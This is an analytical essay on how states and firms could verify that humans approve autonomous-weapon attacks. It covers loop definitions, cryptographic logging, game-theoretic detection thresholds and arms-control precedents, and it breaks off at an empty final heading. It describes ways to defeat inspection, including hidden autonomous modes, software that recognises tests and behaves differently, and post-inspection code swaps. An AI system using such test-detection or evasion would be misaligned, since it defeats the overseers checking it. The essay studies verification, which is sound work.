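# Verifying and Enforcing Human-Decision Requirements Among Rival States and Firms

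## What a human-decision requirement demands and why software hides whether it is kept

A human-decision requirement is a rule or pledge that a person, not a machine, must make a specified kind of decision. Most debate about these rules concerns the use of force. Governments write them for their own armed forces, discuss them with rivals at the United Nations, and dispute them with the companies that supply their software. In each setting, someone who was not present wants to know whether a person actually made the decision.

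The wording of these rules varies widely, even within one text. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill's rules for other weapons are looser. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", operators would need to be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The phrase about judgement comes from the Pentagon's standing policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, and has never been clearly defined. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that officials often say the directive requires a human in the loop, although it contains no such rule.

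A strict requirement also has to specify which decision it reserves for a human. An attack involves finding a possible target, identifying it, choosing it and firing. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) asked whether an operator must place a cursor on the target, or may just say "go" when the machine has found only one group of candidates. A person takes part in both cases, but an operator who only says "go" decides much less.

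### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A hypothetical small armed drone has a camera, an onboard computer that can recognise vehicles, a radio link to an operator and an explosive charge. It is searching a stretch of road and finds a truck.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends its camera image to the operator and waits. It attacks only if the operator approves, and does nothing if nobody answers.

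With a human on the loop, the drone reports the truck and attacks unless the operator stops it. An operator who is distracted, or who has forty drones to watch, therefore allows the attack by not responding.

With the human out of the loop, the drone finds the truck and attacks it. Somebody launched the drone and may have set the boundary of its search area, but nobody looked at this truck beforehand. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know, when switching it on, which target it will strike, or when or where. Commanders can still restrict the kind of target, the area and the duration, or use the weapon only where there are no civilians, but the machine selects the particular truck.

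The Pentagon's vocabulary runs roughly parallel. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has a category of semi-autonomous weapons, close to "in the loop", and one of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, close to "on the loop". It classes the supervised drone as an autonomous weapon all the same, because the drone can select and engage targets without further input. (President Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported; the definitions here are those of the 2023 edition.)

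Even "in the loop" is imprecise. Under the directive, an operator may select a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, and leave the rest to the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* considers a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. A human chose the formation, but it is far from clear whether that counts as choosing each scattered tank, and so whether the drones may attack them one by one.

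### One setting in the software

The three versions of the drone differ in a single condition in the program. The in-the-loop version attacks if it has recognised a target and received an approval. The on-the-loop version attacks if it has recognised a target and, say, ten seconds have passed without a veto. A programmer makes the out-of-the-loop version by deleting the approval or veto condition. The airframe, camera, radio and explosive charge are the same in all three.

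The central difficulty in checking a human-decision requirement for weapons is that compliance can depend on software alone, a point accepted by people who disagree about much else. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, writes that the same physical systems could work with or without human control and that only the control software would differ. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, describes lethal autonomy as sometimes just a setting on an otherwise remotely operated weapon, and contrasts it with a nuclear programme, whose uranium-enrichment centrifuges are large and hard to mistake. The Altius, a drone sold by the American arms maker Anduril, seems to fit Kallenborn's description. According to Just Security, it can carry out a whole mission by itself under supervision, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on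 each strike. A rival that captured an Altius could not tell from the airframe whether operators follow that practice.

Altmann gives two reasons why inspecting the software would not work. Armed forces would regard it as far too intrusive, since a weapon's control program is among the last things they would show an enemy. And the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors had left. Militaries can also update autonomous targeting and scale it up rapidly, according to an article in Small Wars Journal (2026). A state could therefore keep its fleet compliant for years, then change the software in a crisis.

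A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because bomb bays and the mounting points under wings are visible. Altmann would prefer such a ban but considers it a lost cause, since around 40 countries already own armed drones.

Hardware can sometimes show that a drone attacked without an operator's order. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts examined intercepted examples of the V2U, a Russian attack drone, and found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it. Without those parts, the drone could not have received an order to attack. But a working radio does not show that an operator ordered an attack, because the drone may have attacked without using it.

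Navies have used switchable weapons since 1980, when the US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles, on the USS Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search, detect, evaluate, track, engage and assess kills autonomously. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text, describes its two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer picks out the threat and fires, but an operator can override it. In manual mode, the computer shows a "recommend fire" indication and the operator fires the gun. The same gun therefore has a human on the loop in automatic mode and in the loop in manual mode, and observers on a passing ship would have trouble telling which mode it is in.

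The gun has an automatic mode because there is little time to react. According to the same training text, less than a minute passes between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it. Most proposals for a ban therefore allow guns like this one. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt defences against incoming projectiles where human reactions are too slow, provided a person supervises them and they never engage human targets on their own. The Pentagon exempts supervised local-defence weapons that fire at objects, not people, from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. Such exemptions are sensible, but they mean lawful automatic modes will continue to exist, so the inspector's task shifts from finding them to establishing when somebody used them.

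### Rules about ability and rules about conduct

Capability rules and use rules call for very different evidence. A capability rule, such as "No drone may be able to attack without an order," covers what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. A use rule, such as "No drone may attack without an order," covers how people operate the system on each occasion, whatever else it could do.

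To show that it keeps the capability rule, a state would have to prove that no drone it owns has an autonomous option in its software, and that none will be added after the inspection. Gubrud and Altmann call this virtually impossible. To show that it keeps the use rule, the state would have to prove that a person ordered each attack. Past attacks can leave records, so Altmann proposes to give up on certifying weapons in advance and to check attacks afterwards, using a sealed recorder that he and Gubrud call a glass box. However, even a record with no violations would give no assurance about the next attack.

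Official texts often mix rules about what a weapon can do with rules about how it is used. The treaty that Gubrud and Altmann outline would forbid states to develop or possess weapons capable of autonomous target selection, and would also require a human decision for each use of force. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon by its ability, as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, but defines a semi-autonomous weapon by its intended use, as one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. By Just Security's description, the Altius has the ability that defines an autonomous weapon but is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

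Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack is a wartime example of a rule about conduct. Small Wars Journal nonetheless relays reports of a one-off test near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters flew toward the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met and killed two Russian soldiers. If the reports are right, Ukraine already had the ability to attack this way, and only the rule restricted its use.

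Finding out about such a flight is verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Enforcement is whatever other states then do in response, from a protest to sanctions. Kallenborn distinguishes the two and hopes that the prospect of punishment will deter later violations. But a violation that everyone can see may go unpunished, and states regularly respect some rules that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and on blinding lasers, neither of which has any compliance measures. Those examples offer limited reassurance about autonomous weapons, because Gubrud and Altmann expect some of these weapons, especially those built to attack major weapon systems, to have high military importance. They also see a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons officially under human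 control.

### Four claims inside "a human decided"

Suppose the drone destroys the truck and the drone's owner declares that a human made the decision. The records show the approval at 14:02:07 and the explosion at 14:02:15. The owner's statement contains four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

*A command was sent.* This claim is the easiest to support because the operator's console can store the message, the time, and the image on the screen.

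A command does not show whether a person sent it, because a program can produce the same message as a person pressing a button. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest filming the operator's hands on the controls and making the weapon work only with physical keys, for which the operator and commander are each personally accountable. These measures make human control harder to fake, but they do not prevent someone from leaving a key in its slot all week.

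The weapon must have fired because of the human's command. The command must at least come before the shot, so Gubrud and Altmann would compare the time recorded at the console with the time recorded at the weapon. The right order does not prove that the command caused the shot, because a drone that was going to attack at 14:02:15 anyway would leave the same two times. Proving causation requires knowing that the drone would not have fired without the command, which is again a fact about its software.

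*The person exercised judgement.* Gubrud and Altmann require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. An operator who approves every request without looking fails this test but fully satisfies the other three claims. Most states at the 2025 UN talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that states liked the phrase because it names both control and judgement, which serve different functions. A console log provides evidence mainly about control.

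### Hashes and digital signatures

Nearly every scheme for keeping such records honest uses two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record. A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. TANK gives 20 + 2 + 42 + 44 = 108, so its code is 08. Suppose the owner of the drone gives 08 to an inspector today and keeps the word private. If the owner later produces a record that reads TRUCK, the inspector calculates 86 and knows that somebody changed it. This toy is easy to cheat because the single letter H also gives 08. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second record with the same code or work back from the code to the record, although a very short record needs some random padding so that a rival cannot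 try every likely word. An inspector can therefore hold the code for a video for a year without seeing any of the footage, then use it to check whether the video has been changed.

A digital signature ties a code to the holder of a secret number, the private key, and a matching public key lets anyone check it. Suppose the secret is 7 and the public numbers are 3 and 33. To sign the code 8, the owner multiplies seven 8s together, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 2. Anyone can check the signature with the public numbers, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which matches the code. Somebody without the secret 7 would have to guess it. That is easy with a number as small as 33, so real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the key signed this exact code, but not that a person did, because a program that can reach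 the key signs just as well. Neither tool can reveal an attack for which the owner made no record.

### Who needs the proof

Rival states fear both cheating and inspection. A state that waits for human approval may lose its drones or ships to an enemy that has secretly stopped waiting. Altmann describes how this fear can lead even honest parties to start keeping forbidden weapons in case the others do. But an inspection might show an enemy how a weapon works or give it useful battlefield information. Every verification scheme therefore has to reassure states that their rivals are complying without exposing these secrets.

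A company that builds a compulsory human step into its weapon risks losing sales to a competitor that offers a faster one by leaving the step out or making it easy to switch off. Product descriptions are little help to a buyer or regulator because, according to Just Security, contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win the contract. Sellers also claim that the advantage is large. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian companies that make AI-enabled drones, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that the technology "can make you 10,000 times more effective".

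A state and its supplier are nominally on the same side, but they also distrust each other. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell into a public dispute over, among other things, the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier that sets conditions on its software fears that the customer will ignore them where the supplier cannot check. The state fears that a company will switch off something it depends on in a war. The White House responded to the state's concern with a memorandum known as NSPM-11. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. This makes proof harder to arrange, because the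 military may see a connection that lets a supplier check how its software is used as one that could also let the supplier turn it off.

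## When secretly removing the human pays

A state that removes the human approval step from its drones gains speed, and its rival may never find out. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much the state gains, how likely the rival is to notice, and what the state would lose if the rival stopped complying too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, combines these quantities in a single inequality.

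Suppose two rival states have promised that a human will approve every drone attack. Each can comply or cheat. A state gets a payoff T (for temptation) if it cheats alone, R if both comply, P if both cheat, and S if it complies while the other cheats. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and lists state A's payoff first.

| | B complies | B cheats |
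|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and nothing by complying. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had complied.

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said at a summit in Spain in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Dawn. He said they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not.

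### How likely detection has to be

States usually deal with each other for years, so a state that cheats now can lose the benefits of later cooperation. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) discusses how this "shadow of the future" supports cooperation, and how much depends on whether a state can tell if the other side is cooperating. This is hard to tell in the drone case.

Let a round be one year, and let d be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one. With d = 0.9, a payoff next year is worth 90% of the same payoff now. Let q be the chance per round that the rival detects cheating. If it does, both sides cheat from then on. (Milder punishments are possible, and they deter less.)

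A state that cheats for one round gains T − R at once. If the rival notices, the state loses R − P in every later round, and the weighted sum of those losses is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Compliance therefore pays when q times that sum is at least T − R, or

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the immediate gain from cheating is 2 and the later loss is 18, so q must be at least 2/18, or about 11%, to deter cheating. If the payoff from cheating alone is 12 instead of 5, the gain is 9 and q must be at least 50%. The threshold is the same for a state that plans to cheat every year, because it faces the same possible gain and loss each year.

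Even with a detection chance of only 11% a year, a state that cheated every year would have about a 69% chance of being found out within ten years. Inspectors who check a random sample of recorded attacks can raise q by checking more of them.

The required q depends as much on the weight given to the future, d, as on the temptation, T. With d = 0.5 and T = 5, it is 100%. A government that doubts it will survive the year has little reason to protect an agreement whose benefits come later.

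### False alarms

The calculation above assumes that nobody accuses a complying state. In practice, a rival might see a burst of very quick attacks and conclude that no human could have approved them, when a well-trained crew had. Let f be the chance per round that such a false alarm ends the agreement.

It is easiest to count payoffs above P, which is what each side gets once the agreement has collapsed. A complying state earns an extra R − P each round for as long as the agreement lasts. Because the agreement survives a round with probability 1 − f, these extras add up to (R − P)/(1 − d(1 − f)). A persistent cheat earns T − P each round until the rival notices, which adds up to (T − P)/(1 − d(1 − q)). Compliance pays when

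(R − P)/(1 − d(1 − f)) ≥ (T − P)/(1 − d(1 − q)).

The table keeps R = 3 and P = 1. With T = 5 and no false alarms, the agreement is worth 20 more than its collapse. False alarms at 5% a year cut this to 13.8. A complying state then has less to lose, so the required detection rate q rises from 11% to about 21%. Each percentage point of false alarms adds (T − P)/(R − P) points to the required q, which is 2 points when T = 5 and 5.5 points when T = 12.

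| Weight on next round (d) | Payoff for cheating alone (T) | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 12 | even 100% is too low | even 100% is too low |

A more suspicious inspector can therefore remove the incentive to comply. Suppose d = 0.9, T = 12, and an inspector catches 60% of cheats with 1% false alarms. The required rate is 55.5%, so complying is better than cheating. If the inspector then accuses on weaker evidence and catches 75% of cheats, but with 5% false alarms, the required rate rises to 77.5% and complying is no longer better.

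Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output to keep prices high. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members cannot see one another's output. They see only the market price, which can fall because a member secretly produces more or because demand is weak. To deter cheating, the firms agree that whenever the price drops below a certain level, everyone will produce freely for a fixed period and then return to the cartel. In the model nobody cheats, but price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms cannot excuse a low price as bad luck, because cheating would then be safe.

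A temporary breakdown would also suit rival states that expect false alarms. With T = 5, d = 0.9 and 5% false alarms, replacing permanent collapse with a ten-year suspension raises the agreement's total value to a complying state from 23.8 to 25.5, because a false alarm no longer ends it for good. But a suspension deters cheating less than permanent collapse does, so the required detection rate rises from 21% to 27%.

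Makers of autonomous weapons would find it especially hard to tell whether a competitor's weapons still required a human decision. If a competitor's drone suddenly reacts twice as fast, its engineers may have removed the human confirmation step or written better software.

### Greed and fear

None of these conditions includes S, the payoff for complying while the other side cheats, because they assume each state is confident the other is complying now and cover only whether it should break the rule itself. If a state lacks that confidence, its choice can depend entirely on S.

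*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau that theorists also call an assurance game. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so he leaves only if he suspects that someone else will.

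The drone example becomes a stag hunt if we swap two of the numbers, so that complying together is worth 5 and cheating alone is worth 3. If p is the chance that the rival complies, then complying is worth 5p on average and cheating is worth 3p + (1 − p). Compliance is better when p is at least one third. If being cheated means losing the fleet, so that S is −10, a state needs to be about 85% sure that its rival will comply. Doubts that were harmless before are now enough to make both states cheat, even though neither has more to gain from cheating.

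This fits Jervis's view that the harm a state would suffer if exploited drives the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. A state that can absorb a surprise may wait to see what its rival does. In his example of the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought one would be catastrophic. He also reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border. Its author recommended building after comparing the cases in which Britain built, Russia built, or both built, but never considered the case in which neither did.

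Andrew Kydd later put this kind of mistrust into formal models. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, summarise the idea as follows: states may arm without any real conflict of interest because one fears that the other has aggressive aims. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* defines a trustworthy state as one whose best response to cooperation is to cooperate, and adds that a state may also worry about how its rival perceives it. Two trustworthy states could therefore both keep an autonomous mode ready because each suspects that the other distrusts it.

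Evidence of compliance deters cheating in a prisoner's dilemma by raising q, whereas in a stag hunt, where there is nothing to deter, it helps by raising p. A state in a stag hunt should be eager to show its rival that a human approves every attack, because it wants to be believed.

Brekelmans's remark fits either game. A government that does not want to be limited when its adversaries are not fears ending up with S, and it can have that fear even if it would never cheat first. Trachtenberg (2025) is much more pessimistic, arguing in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China do not want stability as the United States understands it and are working against the status quo. Such a state may value mutual restraint no more than open competition. In that case R − P is zero or negative, and no detection rate makes compliance the better choice. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms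 Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement is worth discussing.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that neither game usually captures the problem well, and that theorists need better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The numbers here are invented, and real governments do not know their rival's payoffs. But with different numbers, stronger temptation, less patience and more false alarms would each still raise the detection rate that an agreement needs.

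### When inspection gives away too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access needed to detect cheating also shows the inspecting side how to fight the state it inspects. They point out that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain the rarity, since a state can always prove its compliance by granting enough access.

In their model, one state might arm while the other watches. The watching state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects arming. The first state must be open enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so open that the watching state would rather exploit what it learns by attacking or building up its own forces. If the minimum openness is above the maximum, no deal is possible. Without the maximum, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, by increasing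 monitoring until it was good enough.

That last result is more optimistic than the drone example, where cheating can pay even when detection is certain. The results differ partly because the concessions let the watching state reward compliance, and partly because of timing. Coe and Vaynman assume periods so short that little arming can happen in each, while the cheat in the drone example has a full round of advantage before the rival reacts. The slower reaction seems more realistic if a software update can convert a fleet overnight and the fleet can win a battle the next morning.

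Their historical cases show both limits. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to restrict large warships. The treaties included no inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. Restrictions on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to allow them, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that the Admiralty did not want anyone to know.

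In Iraq after 1991, the office that had hidden the country's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at such sites even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 war if they had been safe for the regime. It is hard to be sure, because the American campaign against Saddam that they describe was already under way.

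The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more hopeful precedent. The United States had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own soil. The negotiators settled for less intrusive checks, including a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

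A human-decision requirement needs a similarly narrow test. An inspector who reads a drone's entire control program can find the code that makes it wait for human approval, but can also learn how the drone recognises a tank and perhaps how to fool it. The owner would want to reveal only that the drone waits for approval.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this hardest. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

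| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties without inspections |
| Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: treaties with close inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Five technologies fall in it, and the only agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. They expect military AI to fall there too, because any sign of a system's purpose would be deep in its code. Five cases are not many, and states may have had other reasons for not restricting drones. A human-decision requirement also differs slightly from the problem they studied, because the permitted and forbidden uses are both military. A drone that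 waits for approval and one that does not may be kept in the same hangar, which makes them even harder to tell apart.

The two articles give different reasons why the superpowers agreed to limit missile numbers in the early 1970s, after talks on a freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the Soviet missiles. These had used the same boosters and launch sites as space launchers, but by the late 1960s they were going into hardened silos, which looked nothing like a space centre. Better satellites would not reveal whether a drone's software requires human approval. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, however, states could make verification easier by making drones that require approval look different from those that don't, for instance by building the approval step into separate hardware.

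For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing behaviour instead of capabilities, as a use rule does. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

### Firms in a race

Companies competing to deliver a weapon first may cut back on human control without secretly breaching a treaty. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They note that it also applies to other technology races with a large prize for the winner.

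Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A successful winner gets 1. The losers get 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

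Suppose no team knows how skilled anybody is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to its risk of disaster, but that risk matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and if μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety.

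With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals, it is 80%. If the two rivals are half as hostile (e = 0.5), both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

In this model, the risk is higher when everyone's skill is public. For the two bitter rivals, it rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a narrow lead has to cut corners to keep it. This result concerns information about skill, not about precautions, so a scheme that showed whether a competitor had kept its human approval step, without showing how good its product was, would avoid the problem. States face much the same requirement when they try to keep an inspection narrow.

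A drone maker may be even more tempted than these teams. In the model, the winner suffers from any disaster it causes, whereas a company that sells a drone without an approval step gets paid on delivery, and soldiers and civilians bear most of the harm when the drone attacks the wrong target. But arms buyers award many contracts over the years and can insist on an approval step, so a single race for one prize exaggerates the pressure in that respect.

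### How large the gain is

These results all depend on the size of T − R, the gain from removing the human while the rival keeps one. With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, compliance fails when T exceeds 21, even if violations are certain to be detected. A drone maker told NPR that AI could make its user 10,000 times more effective. If that were even roughly true, no verification scheme could protect the rule.

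Autonomous weapons do well in some cases. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) described Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which 117 drones took off from hiding places inside Russia to attack strategic bombers. By his account, they had been trained with AI to recognise the bombers, and they navigated and identified their targets autonomously. But the Ukrainians had also smuggled the drones close to their targets and achieved complete surprise. Brekelmans does not separate the effect of autonomy from these advantages, and the raid alone cannot show how much worse human pilots with a working radio link would have done.

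Removing the human helps most when the enemy jams the link, the weapon has only seconds to react, or one operator has too many drones to watch. Elsewhere the gain can be tiny. If a drone with a clear radio link finds a parked truck, waiting for an operator's approval takes a few seconds, too little time for the truck to get away.

In the same speech, Brekelmans also warned that AI can misidentify targets, amplify errors and escalate a situation beyond human control. Suppose that under heavy jamming, 100 drones that wait for approval destroy 40 valid targets, while 100 autonomous ones destroy 60 but also hit four things that an operator would have spared. The autonomous drones are better only if each wrong hit does less harm than destroying five valid targets does good. Now suppose the link to the operator works well and the drones that wait destroy 58. The autonomous drones then destroy only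 two more valid targets for the same four mistakes, and their advantage disappears if a wrong hit does half as much harm as destroying a valid target does good.

When T is no greater than R, a state that trusts its rival to comply will keep the rule even if it would not be caught breaking it. This requires the state that removes the human to suffer from the resulting mistakes itself, as it does when its drones hit its own troops or draw a neutral country into the war. It may suffer very little if they hit enemy civilians, so self-interest protects those civilians much less than it protects the state's own troops.

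The gain also changes over time. In peacetime an autonomous mode gives no advantage in battle, so T might be only 3.2, and with d = 0.9 a detection chance of about 1% would be enough. In a war that the state fears losing, T might jump to 12 while d falls to 0.7. The formula then gives a required detection rate of 193%, which is impossible. A rival that foresees this has reason to prepare its own autonomous mode even while both sides are complying.

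## What inspectors and adversaries can see from outside

The detection rate q depends on what a rival can observe. If the owner agrees, inspectors can examine weapons before anyone uses them. Once fighting starts, an enemy can film attacks and collect wreckage without the owner's consent.

### Inspecting weapons before use

European states have long counted and measured one another's weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) limited tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and the Vienna Document, another European agreement, covers the exchange of military information. According to Altmann, states under the two agreements provide photographs of each type of major weapon and, for battle tanks, the calibre of the main gun and the unladen weight. They also accept inspections and let observers watch manoeuvres. Calibre and weight are useful for verification because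 inspectors can check them on the spot and the owner cannot change them quickly.

The treaty is now defunct, but the Vienna Document remains valid. Inspectors could examine armed drones in much the same way. They could count the drones, measure them and look for hard points, the mounts under the fuselage or wings that carry weapons. With the casing open, they could also look for a radio receiver and a processor able to recognise targets. Altmann proposes that states exchange data about their remotely controlled weapons, including the weapons' size.

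Such an inspection would show how many armed drones a state has declared and what they can carry. It would also reveal a drone with no receiver, which cannot receive an operator's approval in flight. But the small drone described earlier has a receiver and a processor whether the human is in the loop, on the loop or out of it, so it would pass in all three versions.

To tell those versions apart, inspectors would have to read the control software. Of Altmann's two objections, that this is too intrusive and that the owner could change the software afterwards, the second is harder to answer. A small team of trusted experts might reduce the loss of secrecy, but they would still learn only what the drone was running on the day they came. (Remote attestation, in which a chip reports what software is running, is one proposed answer.)

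Inspectors could test a drone instead of reading its code. They would show it a target, withhold approval and see whether it attacks. But a programmer can hide the autonomous mode behind a password, or write software that recognises a test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a good record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used system of checks has had no known major failure, although few states are known to have tried to cheat under those systems.

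States without nuclear weapons declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold and where they keep them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count and weigh the containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material between visits. Because inspectors cannot measure everything closely, they check a random selection large enough to give a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

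Random sampling would also work for the visible features of drones. Suppose 10% of a large fleet has no radio receiver. The chance that n randomly chosen drones all have one is 0.9ⁿ, so inspectors who open 22 drones have a 90% chance of finding at least one without a receiver. If only 1% of the fleet has no receiver, they have to open about 230 for the same chance.

A sample of a drone's software would go out of date much faster than a sample of nuclear material. The IAEA typically inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Baker notes that critics consider these intervals outdated, because modern plants can enrich uranium much faster than plants could when the agency set its goals. Drone inspectors would have to return before the owner could upload a new program, perhaps within minutes, to catch a conversion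 in time.

Nuclear inspectors can also confirm one property of a weapon without seeing the rest. Under New START, a US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, the host country opened the front end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty posed a harder problem because the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that distinguished the two by their neutron emissions.

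The detector worked because the two missiles contained different warheads, but two drones that differ by one condition in their software weigh the same and emit the same radiation. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of these physical measurements, and that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. The difficulty of reverse-engineering matters more for predicting what a drone will recognise as a tank than for finding the approval step, which can be ordinary code.

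Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties that regulate the training of large models with thousands of specialised chips in data centres. However, Baker finds no obvious nuclear precedent for catching violations with limited access to source code or AI hardware.

Some nuclear methods would still help. The START I treaty required different missile types to have visible distinguishing features, which is a precedent for making drones with a separate approval unit look different from the rest. Baker also found that the strongest nuclear inspections grew out of weaker ones, so even a simple exchange of drone numbers might be a useful start.

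Nuclear inspectors have also missed undeclared weapons work. Iraq came close to building a bomb, doing some of the work in buildings next to sites that inspectors were visiting. Inspectors working under the same kind of agreement also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. The IAEA later gained wider powers to search but still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. Secret drones would be harder to find, because storing them in a warehouse doesn't scatter distinctive particles the way enriching uranium to weapons grade does.

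### Speed and numbers

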